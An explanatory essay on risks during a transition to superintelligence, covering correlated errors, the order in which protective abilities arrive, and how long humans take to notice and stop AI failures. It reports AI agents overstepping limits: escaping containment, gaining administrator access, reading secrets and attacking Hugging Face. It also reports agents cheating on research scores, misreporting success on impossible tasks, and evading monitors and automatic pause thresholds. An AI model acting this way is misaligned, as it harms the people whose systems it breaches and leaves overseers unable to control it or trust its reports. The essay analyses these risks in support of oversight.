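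A superintelligence might be better at philosophy than any human, since it could read everything, notice contradictions that people miss and have no loyalty to a particular school. But training on human approval could also make it good at producing persuasive arguments, whether or not they are sound. Until someone knows how to distinguish skill at philosophy from skill at persuasion, the safest policy is to avoid irreversible actions that depend on a disputed philosophical answer. An aligned AI could follow that policy without knowing the answer.

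### A million copies

All these mistakes become more dangerous when many copies of the same AI are at work. Imagine a million copies that each take 100 consequential actions a day, with a one in a billion chance that any given action causes a disaster. In 30 days they take three billion actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(3,000,000,000) ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

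The chance is about 10% after the first day. Reducing the monthly chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 300 billion. A million copies is a reasonable assumption, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of at least two million AI researchers.

The one-in-a-billion failure rate is an invented number, and the real rate would be very hard to establish by testing. If a system completes n actions without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore require the copies to complete three billion actions without a failure. If their true rate were exactly one in a billion, they would have a 95% chance of causing at least one disaster during the test. Developers could run the test in a simulation, but then the result would depend on how closely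 the simulation matched the world.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The table keeps the average risk at one in a billion per action but changes how it is distributed.

| Nature of the risk | Chance of at least one disaster in 30 days | Expected number of disasters if the flaw is present |
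|---|---|---|
| Every action carries a one in a billion risk | 95% | 3 |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw that raises the risk to one in 100 million | 10% | 30 |
| 1% chance of a shared flaw that raises the risk to one in 10 million | 1% | 300 |

In the first row every model has the ordinary error rate, and in the other rows a model without the flaw causes no disasters. Shared flaws therefore improve the odds of getting through the month without a disaster, provided that the average risk stays the same. This is a large benefit if the first disaster would be irreversible, but it may be no benefit if the disasters are survivable. Independent errors at a rate of one in a billion would cause a disaster about every ten days, which gives people some time to respond to each, while a model with the flaw in the last row would cause one roughly every two and a half hours.

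Shared flaws also make it less effective to have the copies check one another. If a second copy caught 99% of dangerous actions, the 95% chance of a disaster would fall to about 3%. But if half of the dangerous actions came from a blind spot that the checker shared, and it missed all of those while catching 99% of the rest, the chance would still be about 78%. Adding more checkers of the same type would barely change it.

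### Would it know its own limits?

The main objection to all of this is that a superintelligence would understand it at least as well as people do. It would know that it was new to its abilities, that safety arguments can be flawed and that its copies shared blind spots. It would also see how little is lost by waiting. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay gives up only about a billionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion. An aligned AI that cared about the long term should therefore be extremely cautious.

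This argument is strong for an AI that has no rivals and can take its time, but weaker when other people set the timetable. About 60 million people die every year, and many of those hoping for a cure would not consider another year's delay a minor loss. A company or government that feared being overtaken would also be impatient. If an AI refused tasks that looked safe to its overseers, they might treat its caution as a fault and train it to be bolder. They could be right, since holding back a good vaccine during a pandemic would also be a deadly mistake.

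Knowing one's limits is also a skill that takes practice. Weather forecasters are good at judging their own uncertainty because they make a prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right. Nobody gets such feedback about events that have never happened. An AI could learn from other fields how often confident arguments fail, and apply that rate to its own. It would then be less confident in general, but still wouldn't know which of its arguments were bad.

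The objection is probably correct about a mature superintelligence, which would have had time to find its own weaknesses. It is much less convincing about the early part of the transition, when an AI may be far better at engineering than at judging when to stop. The outcome then depends on what restrains the AI during that period.

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treats the "non-malicious mistake" as a separate type of failure, and has sections on layered mistake detection, injunctions and a hardware "flight recorder". He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they might work for a while but would fail completely in the long run. He also wanted the AI to pay attention to what its programmers intended, so that it would do the right thing even where they had defined it badly. He expected programmers to keep a "professionally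 paranoid awareness of the risks" even when all the evidence was reassuring.

This approach works better against honest mistakes than against hidden hostility, because a well-meaning AI would want its errors caught. It could keep complete records, ask for a second opinion and accept a rule against irreversible actions, even when it was confident that an action was safe. The rule would sometimes stop it from doing something good. Its developers would have to decide how much of that to tolerate, and an AI in the incompetence gap is a poor judge of this.

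A superintelligence's list of its possible mistakes needs a second opinion from somewhere else. Ord and colleagues recount that Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions for billions of years, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The corrected calculation still put the risk extremely low. Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, several separate arguments for the same conclusion, and a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real. For a superintelligence, a useful red team would need AIs with different training and different methods, and a company in a race might have only one system capable enough.

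## Checking whether protective abilities arrive before dangerous ones

A red team can prevent a disaster only if it is good enough before someone runs the dangerous experiment. Other safeguards that rely on AI also depend on timing. If AI learns to design vaccines a year before it learns to design viruses, the world becomes safer, but if it learns them in the opposite order, millions of people could die.

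### How speed can reverse the order

Because AI improves fastest where it gets quick and reliable feedback, some of the most useful protective abilities are among the hardest to train. An attempt to break into a computer system clearly succeeds or fails, but nobody has a similar test of whether a treaty will hold or whether a new model is trustworthy.

The rest of the world also speeds up unevenly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Human decisions may hardly speed up. To illustrate this, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the technological change between 1925 and 2025 happening while people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the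 Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

This can change the order of events. In a made-up example, a dangerous technology needs ten years of research at today's pace, while the defence against it needs eight years of research and one year of construction, so the defence is ready a year early. If AI makes research ten times faster but construction still takes a year, the dangerous technology arrives after 12 months and the defence after nearly 22. People are then exposed for almost ten months, even though the defence arrives much sooner than it would have without AI. With these numbers, the order reverses once research runs at more than twice its present speed.

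### Which problems can wait for better AI

If an aligned superintelligence could solve every other problem, there would be little point in working on those problems now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems, such as drug discovery, where years of searching by hand would be mostly wasted if a much faster AI were about to arrive. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology that reshapes people's preferences, to come late enough that preparing early has limited value.

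By their test, people should prepare now for any remaining problem if it will arise before AI can help manage it, or if the opportunity to solve it will disappear before then.

An opportunity can disappear because institutions are slow. A treaty may take years to negotiate even with excellent advice, and the politicians and executives in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken their jobs long before. Early rules can also last, so the norms governments are now working out for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later.

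Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. So they could agree in advance that the winner of a race to superintelligence will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A superintelligence could draft a better treaty than any diplomat, but by then the winner would have no reason to sign it.

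People can also change which problems pass the test. They could collect the data needed to train AI for a particular protective task, or postpone the problem, for example with a temporary ban on sending probes to settle other solar systems. Protective abilities are also of little use to a government if its officials can't use them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful models.

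The test depends on forecasting when AI will be able to manage a given problem, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. Preparing too late is the worse mistake, because it could mean facing the problem without any help, while preparing too early wastes some effort.

### Seizing power with intermediate AI

An AI trying to take over the world by itself would have to acquire money, hardware and influence without anyone stopping it. A president, a general or the head of an AI company already has much of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that humans could use AI to seize power before any AI could do so alone, because the AI would only have to supply what they lacked.

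Plotters who lack obedient soldiers might use AI systems instead. If a country automated part of its military, an insider could add hidden instructions to the systems, or a leader could order them to suppress the opposition. A company at the technological frontier might build its own new force. These plots would need AI that can replace the people who might refuse to take part, but not AI that can outwit humanity.

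If the plot succeeded, a later and much wiser superintelligence would probably not undo it, because the people who had seized power would control that superintelligence. This is an early problem in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense. Better alignment could make it worse, because an AI that faithfully obeys its developer is more useful to a developer trying to seize power than one that often gets things wrong.

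AI could protect people here by refusing to take part, but it is hard to specify when it should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional, the AI needs some threshold for how confident it must be before it refuses. Developers would need to set that threshold before an army depends on the system, and a would-be autocrat would have strong reason to prevent them.

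Human involvement also gives defenders some advantages. Conspirators quarrel, leak and boast, and courts and police have long experience with them. No coup of this type has happened, so the claim about order is based only on reasoning. It is still fairly convincing, because adding a powerful human ally should make almost any takeover easier.

### When defence depends on physical work

Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines to explain why faster research may favour attackers. AI could speed up the design of both. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

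The COVID-19 pandemic shows how little faster design might help. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators authorised it only in December. Instant design would have saved almost none of that time, because trials and manufacturing took most of it and procedure took some. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

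A virus can spread widely in that time. If infections double every four days, 100 cases become 100 million in about 80 days. AI could speed up trials and production, but it would have to speed them up enormously to overtake a fast epidemic that had already started.

Attackers also have physical work to do, since they must make the virus and release it. The imbalance that Chan and colleagues describe is greatest after the release. Defenders can get ahead by doing the slow manufacturing before then, but they have to start before they know exactly what they will face. Masks, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air and systems that detect new pathogens can help against viruses that nobody has designed yet.

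Drones raise a similar difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, and they note that a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it. A hidden factory could therefore produce a threatening swarm for less than it would cost a country to prepare for one.

Some defensive technologies are themselves dangerous. A nuclear power with an effective missile shield could attack without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the shield was ready. Whether an ability is protective can depend on who gets it first and whether others can get it soon afterwards.

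### Cyberattack as an early arrival

In cybersecurity, attack and defence both consist mostly of digital work. One AI can find a flaw in a program, another can write the fix, and the developer can send it to millions of machines over the internet. Chan and colleagues therefore think defence could keep pace with attack. Defenders also have the source code of their own software and can test it before anyone else sees it.

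The ability to attack has nonetheless arrived quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports measurements from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and calculates a time horizon similar to METR's. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that it would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

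In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from threefold to sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that take an expert at least eight hours.

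AISI also builds simulated company networks and gives the models a foothold inside them. An attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps to complete. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a different network attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results clearly show that cyber ability grew faster than AISI's own recent estimates, but they are weaker evidence of the harm that would follow. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and six long tasks are too few to show where the models would become unreliable. More importantly, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI adds that the models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. The tests therefore couldn't show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against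 a well-defended system. However, the shorter tasks each limited how much text a model could produce, which made the models look weaker than they were.

Later evidence suggests that good defences still work. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, about trying frontier models in public-sector cyber defence, warns that high scores on defensive tests in artificial environments don't necessarily carry over to real ones.

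Defenders may have only a few months when they can use the best models and most attackers can't. AISI found that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means open models can handle tasks about a third to half as long as the best closed models can.

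Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders find a flaw and publish a fix immediately, and attackers get an equally good model five months later. If people fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, only 3% are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If fixing half of them takes a year, as it might for hospital equipment or factory controllers that are hard to switch off, 75% are still vulnerable. So even in cybersecurity, physical machines and the people who maintain them can slow defence.

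### Automated researchers on known faults

The most valuable protective ability would be skill at making the next AI safe. If early systems had it, each generation could help align its successor, and trust in one system could extend to the next. Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this idea and got very different results, even though both relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, revealing private information, and giving harmful help in response to trick prompts. For each fault, five AI agents did research in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the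 code, the agent trained a small open-weight model on a single chip for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each AI tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, so a method could do well only by improving the model's results on every one. For example, a method that achieved 60% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

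For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the AI researchers never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to an automated audit that used longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the AI researchers optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so an automated researcher can evidently meet a narrow target without fixing the underlying fault.

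For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The AI researchers could repeatedly revise their ideas after seeing how well they worked, while the people couldn't. The optimizer's curse also inflates the AI result more, because that result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each fault. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The best of four, roughly the number of ideas people submitted per fault, would be about one standard error too high.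 Results on the unseen benchmark make it unlikely that the AI methods succeeded just by luck, but the comparison with people is still unfair.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on the automated audit to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The result is encouraging because a weaker AI improved a stronger one, but Sonnet 5 searched for improvements using the same audit that produced the final score.

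Chen and colleagues confirmed that the AIs doing the research cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these AIs resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. The true rate could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final checking, and any trick it can't recognise would be missing from the count.

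The study is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of faults that people have already described and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out faults with no benchmark, including any that first appear in more capable systems. Some faults might also show up only after an AI has worked independently for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The study also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

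### Research without a score to improve

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model is used to. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, as well as chips for experiments. The original authors then graded Claude's papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

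Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments without help. They also started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human researchers, but then showed poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

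Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have rethought the research. Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a sign that AI is better at judging research than at doing it. They can't be sure, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

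An agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signals would. This mistake is especially worrying for safety research, because a researcher who reasoned this way could test a model for deception a few times, find none, and declare it honest.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and both human verdicts were clear. Newer models may do better, so the result is best read as a description of models in mid-2026.

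Together, the studies suggest that these abilities are arriving in a worrying order. AI can already raise a safety score, but in mid-2026 it was still poor at judging whether a piece of research supported its conclusion. A company that automated both tasks at the same time could make its models look steadily safer without knowing whether they were safer.

### Safety work that looks right

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that this sort of failure is more likely to cause catastrophe than early AI that plots against its developers. In his scenario, a company asks an early AI to work out how to align a superintelligence. The AI's solution is wrong in a way that nobody notices, and the solution gets its first real test when the company builds the superintelligence. Methods for catching a scheming AI would not help, because the early AI has no hidden agenda.

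*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors. One such task is deciding how much a model's honesty in tests reveals about its behaviour when it has real power. If developers train an AI on human verdicts about such questions, it learns to give answers that people approve of, including wrong ones.

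This could make research look better as it gets worse. In a hypothetical case, 20 of every 100 AI-written safety papers are wrong. At first, reviewers catch 18 of those and accept the other 82 papers, about 2% of which are wrong. After further training, the AI still makes 20 mistakes, but they are so much more convincing that reviewers catch only 6. Reviewers now accept 94 papers, about 15% of which are wrong. The rejection rate has fallen from 18% to 6%, which managers could easily mistake for progress.

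AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Later, the AI's arguments might use concepts that no human understands. The volume of work would pressure reviewers to read quickly.

Even correct papers can lead to a false conclusion. If ten papers each halve the odds that a new model is scheming, an initial 50% chance falls to about 0.1%. But the papers may all depend on the same theory of how AI minds work. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers therefore provide no evidence, the chance that the model is scheming is about 5%, some fifty times higher.

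Critics can reply that human researchers also produce convincing errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to drop the idea. If people couldn't tell good alignment research from bad, they couldn't trust their own work either. This is a fair point, but being wrong about the aether did little harm while physicists gathered evidence. Bowkis and colleagues stress that a false safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

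Checking is also often easier than inventing. A reviewer needs to find only one fatal flaw, and other AIs can help look for it. The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is mildly reassuring, since the agents' bad papers looked bad to experts and the agents did not seriously try to hide their failures. Wentworth, however, worries about systems good enough to remove the obvious flaws while leaving the deeper ones.

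The most promising way to expose such work is to ask the AI questions whose answers only the examiner knows. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of them, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. The developers could easily spot the false claims only because they knew the tasks had no honest solution.

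Researchers could do the same with projects completed too recently to be in an AI's training data, and see whether the AI reaches the conclusions that later proved correct. They could also have non-experts supervise an AI on problems that only experts can judge. If the non-experts are satisfied and the experts are not, the difference shows how many plausible errors get past a supervisor who knows less than the AI.

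Auditors could estimate roughly how many errors reviewers miss by planting some. If auditors hide 50 errors in a collection of safety papers and reviewers find 30, the reviewers catch 60%. If they also find 12 genuine errors, the papers probably contained about 20, so about 8 remain undiscovered. The real number could be much higher if genuine errors are subtler than planted ones. A harder test would be to have the AI predict the results of safety experiments before anyone runs them, because a theory that only sounds right should fail when its predictions are specific and surprising.

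### What a judge would want to see first

No single test can establish that the protective abilities have arrived. A judge could reasonably ask for these six before developers let AI run most of its own research:

1. AI researchers can tell when their results don't support their conclusions. Examiners could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues on dozens of unpublished papers, and mix in human work so that the graders don't know which is which.
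2. Reviewers can catch convincing errors. An outside group could plant errors in real safety research and count how many survive. Any AI reviewers should come from a different developer than the AI researchers.
3. Automated repairs work on unfamiliar faults. Examiners could keep an entire type of fault secret, and test for it again after the model has had further training.
4. Defenders repair software before most attackers can exploit it. Regulators could compare the time that hospitals, banks and power companies take to install repairs with the lag between closed and open-weight models. Testers could also attack networks that have active defenders.
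5. Physical defences already exist. Inspectors can count masks and air-disinfection systems, and a surprise drill can measure the number of days between the identification of a new pathogen and the first million doses of a vaccine.
6. AI refuses to help its own developer or government seize power. Independent testers with full access could play insiders who issue a series of orders that each look lawful, and search the system for hidden instructions.

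## Measuring how long humans would have to notice a failure and stop it

A developer could pass those six checks and still run a system with a fault nobody had thought to test for. People would then have to catch the failure while it was happening. Intervention time is the time between the start of a failure and the last moment humans could stop it. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had allowed, and the dates show how long people took to respond.

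### Five steps that have to fit

People usually have to notice a failure, find its cause, decide what to do, do it, and confirm that it worked. They succeed if

noticing + finding the cause + deciding + acting + confirming < intervention time

The steps can overlap. An operator may stop a machine before knowing what is wrong with it, which saves time but can make the failure worse. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While engineers were still looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, and the losses grew faster.

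Companies can measure and shorten the time they need to notice a failure and stop it. How long they would have depends on how quickly the AI gains access, copies and human help, and on whether it resists. Nobody has measured how long that would be for a superintelligence.

### Noticing

About 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. There had been signs of trouble over the previous two months. OpenAI's technical report dates the first post on an improvised message board to 12 May. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended, and an internal team saw some of this at around the same time.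 In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

So some employees had noticed the problem weeks before anyone with the authority to stop the tests understood it. False alarms make this kind of delay hard to shorten. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000. Staff get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the company needs more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts, almost entirely on false alarms.

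OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts about the agents on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all of which fell on weekends. The attack on Hugging Face also began on a Saturday. This may be a coincidence, but agents keep working at weekends, when most security teams are smaller. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other repairs, a change to its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

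Quieter failures can take much longer to notice. An attack that spreads across many machines tends to break things, whereas an agent that only reads files may leave only a log entry. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

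OpenAI now uses other AI models to check its agents' written reasoning and actions, and aims to have them alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and a known pattern is easier to catch than a new one.

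### Finding the cause

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July. When the company announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's tools flagged strange activity inside its own research systems that seemed unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the same credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they connected the incidents the day they compared it. A rule requiring AI developers to search their own records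 whenever someone reports an attack by AI agents might have saved several days.

AI can make this step much faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. It then switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. Other defenders could avoid this delay by choosing and testing such a model before they need it.

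Working out why the agents had behaved this way took longer. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR published its findings on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had traced the attack. Even then, OpenAI and METR explained the behaviour differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their test, while METR thinks most of them were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

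An AI can be shut down before anyone fully understands why it failed, but developers need a full explanation before they can safely restart, since a successor trained in the same way may have the same fault. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR also suggests narrower early investigations that could establish the basic facts sooner.

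### Deciding

OpenAI's most damaging delay came from a decision not to stop a cybersecurity test. On 27 June, the day of the alert, responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Their advice is easier to understand because the agents had been assigned to hack things, so hacking looked normal.

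The agents continued until 4 July, when their activity crashed an internal service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, brought a rebuilt version online and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

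A simple rule shows why waiting for proof is a mistake. If stopping costs C, failing to stop a real emergency costs L, and p is the chance that the emergency is real, people should stop when

p > C/L

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and an escape would cost $100 million. Staff should then pause whenever they think the chance of an escape is above 0.1%. If they wait until an escape seems more likely than not, their threshold is 500 times too high. The right threshold is even lower when the possible loss is irreversible, because the loss is then enormous.

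Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. Exchanges already use automatic pauses. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a five-second pause in a major futures market helped to halt the fall in prices. People had to agree on that rule beforehand because five seconds is too short to deliberate. But an AI might learn to stay just below the level that triggers such a rule.

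Governments are likely to decide more slowly than companies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that "loss of control" now appears in legislation and company policies, but officials have no shared, usable understanding of what it means. Officials who have to define the term during an emergency will lose time that a written threshold could have saved.

### Acting and confirming

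OpenAI's response on 19 July was much faster. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In those hours, agents gained full control of an underlying machine and read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and keys), including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Three minutes before responders began stopping the tests, one agent solved the problem OpenAI had assigned it.

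OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with its monitoring. A system trying to stay in control would have had good reason to do so. OpenAI is now building a tool that can stop every test of a given type across the company, which should shorten this step considerably.

Confirming that the models had been shut down took longer than the initial response. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run involving that family of models was shut down. Someone then found another saved version of the model in light use, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July.

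Responders also have to find whatever a failed system has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face came across material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

An incomplete clean-up would be especially dangerous with an AI that copies itself. If responders destroyed 99% of 1,000 copies and the remaining ten doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again in less than a week. The surviving copies might also have learned how responders found the others.

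### The same delays at ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues think AI research could run at ten times its present speed within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, AI would advance as much during each day of delay in noticing or stopping a failure as it does in ten days now.

| Delay in 2026 | Length | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's alert until it began stopping the tests, 19 July | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
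| From the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems until it cut them off, 11–13 July | 2 days | 20 days |
| From the end of the attack until OpenAI traced it, 13–20 July | 7 days | 70 days |
| From tracing the attack to shutting down the last known version of the model, 20–29 July | 9 days | 90 days |
| From the first alert until OpenAI traced the attack, 27 June–20 July | 23 days | 7.6 months |
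| From the opening of the Medicare files until the Australian government knew, 18 June–10 September | 84 days | 2.3 years |

AI's time horizon doubles about every three months, so it would double less than once in 70 days, and a company that needed a week to trace a failure would still be dealing with roughly the same generation of AI. But in 2.3 years it would double more than nine times, a more than 500-fold increase. By the time a government heard about the failure, the system responsible could be long obsolete, and its successors might have inherited the fault.

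The length of these delays depends on when one starts counting. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, counts about ten days from the intrusion. OpenAI traced the attack 55 days after 26 May, when agents were already getting onto the internet without permission.

More importantly, the table shows how long people took to respond, but not how much time they had. None of these systems was superintelligent, and people recovered from every incident. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons that METR couldn't establish, so Hugging Face never had to stop the full group. The dates can't show whether a similar delay with a more capable system would have been harmless or fatal.

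The comparison is also too pessimistic in one respect, because a world with faster AI research would have faster AI responders. If AI could do 90% of the work in a seven-day response ten times faster, the response would take about 32 hours, and AI research would make 13 days of progress in that time instead of 70. The slow parts would probably be those where people have to understand something, agree on it or take responsibility for it.

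In another respect it is too optimistic, because people can calculate a delay only for failures they eventually notice. If an agent broke its rules in 2026 and nobody has found out, the delay is still growing and isn't in any table.

### Why there might be more time

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, and that even a capable AI would take time to affect the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned them.

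Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is spreading in a similar way. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe enough to allow the next. If AI gets power over hospitals, factories and armies this slowly, people will have years to find its faults.

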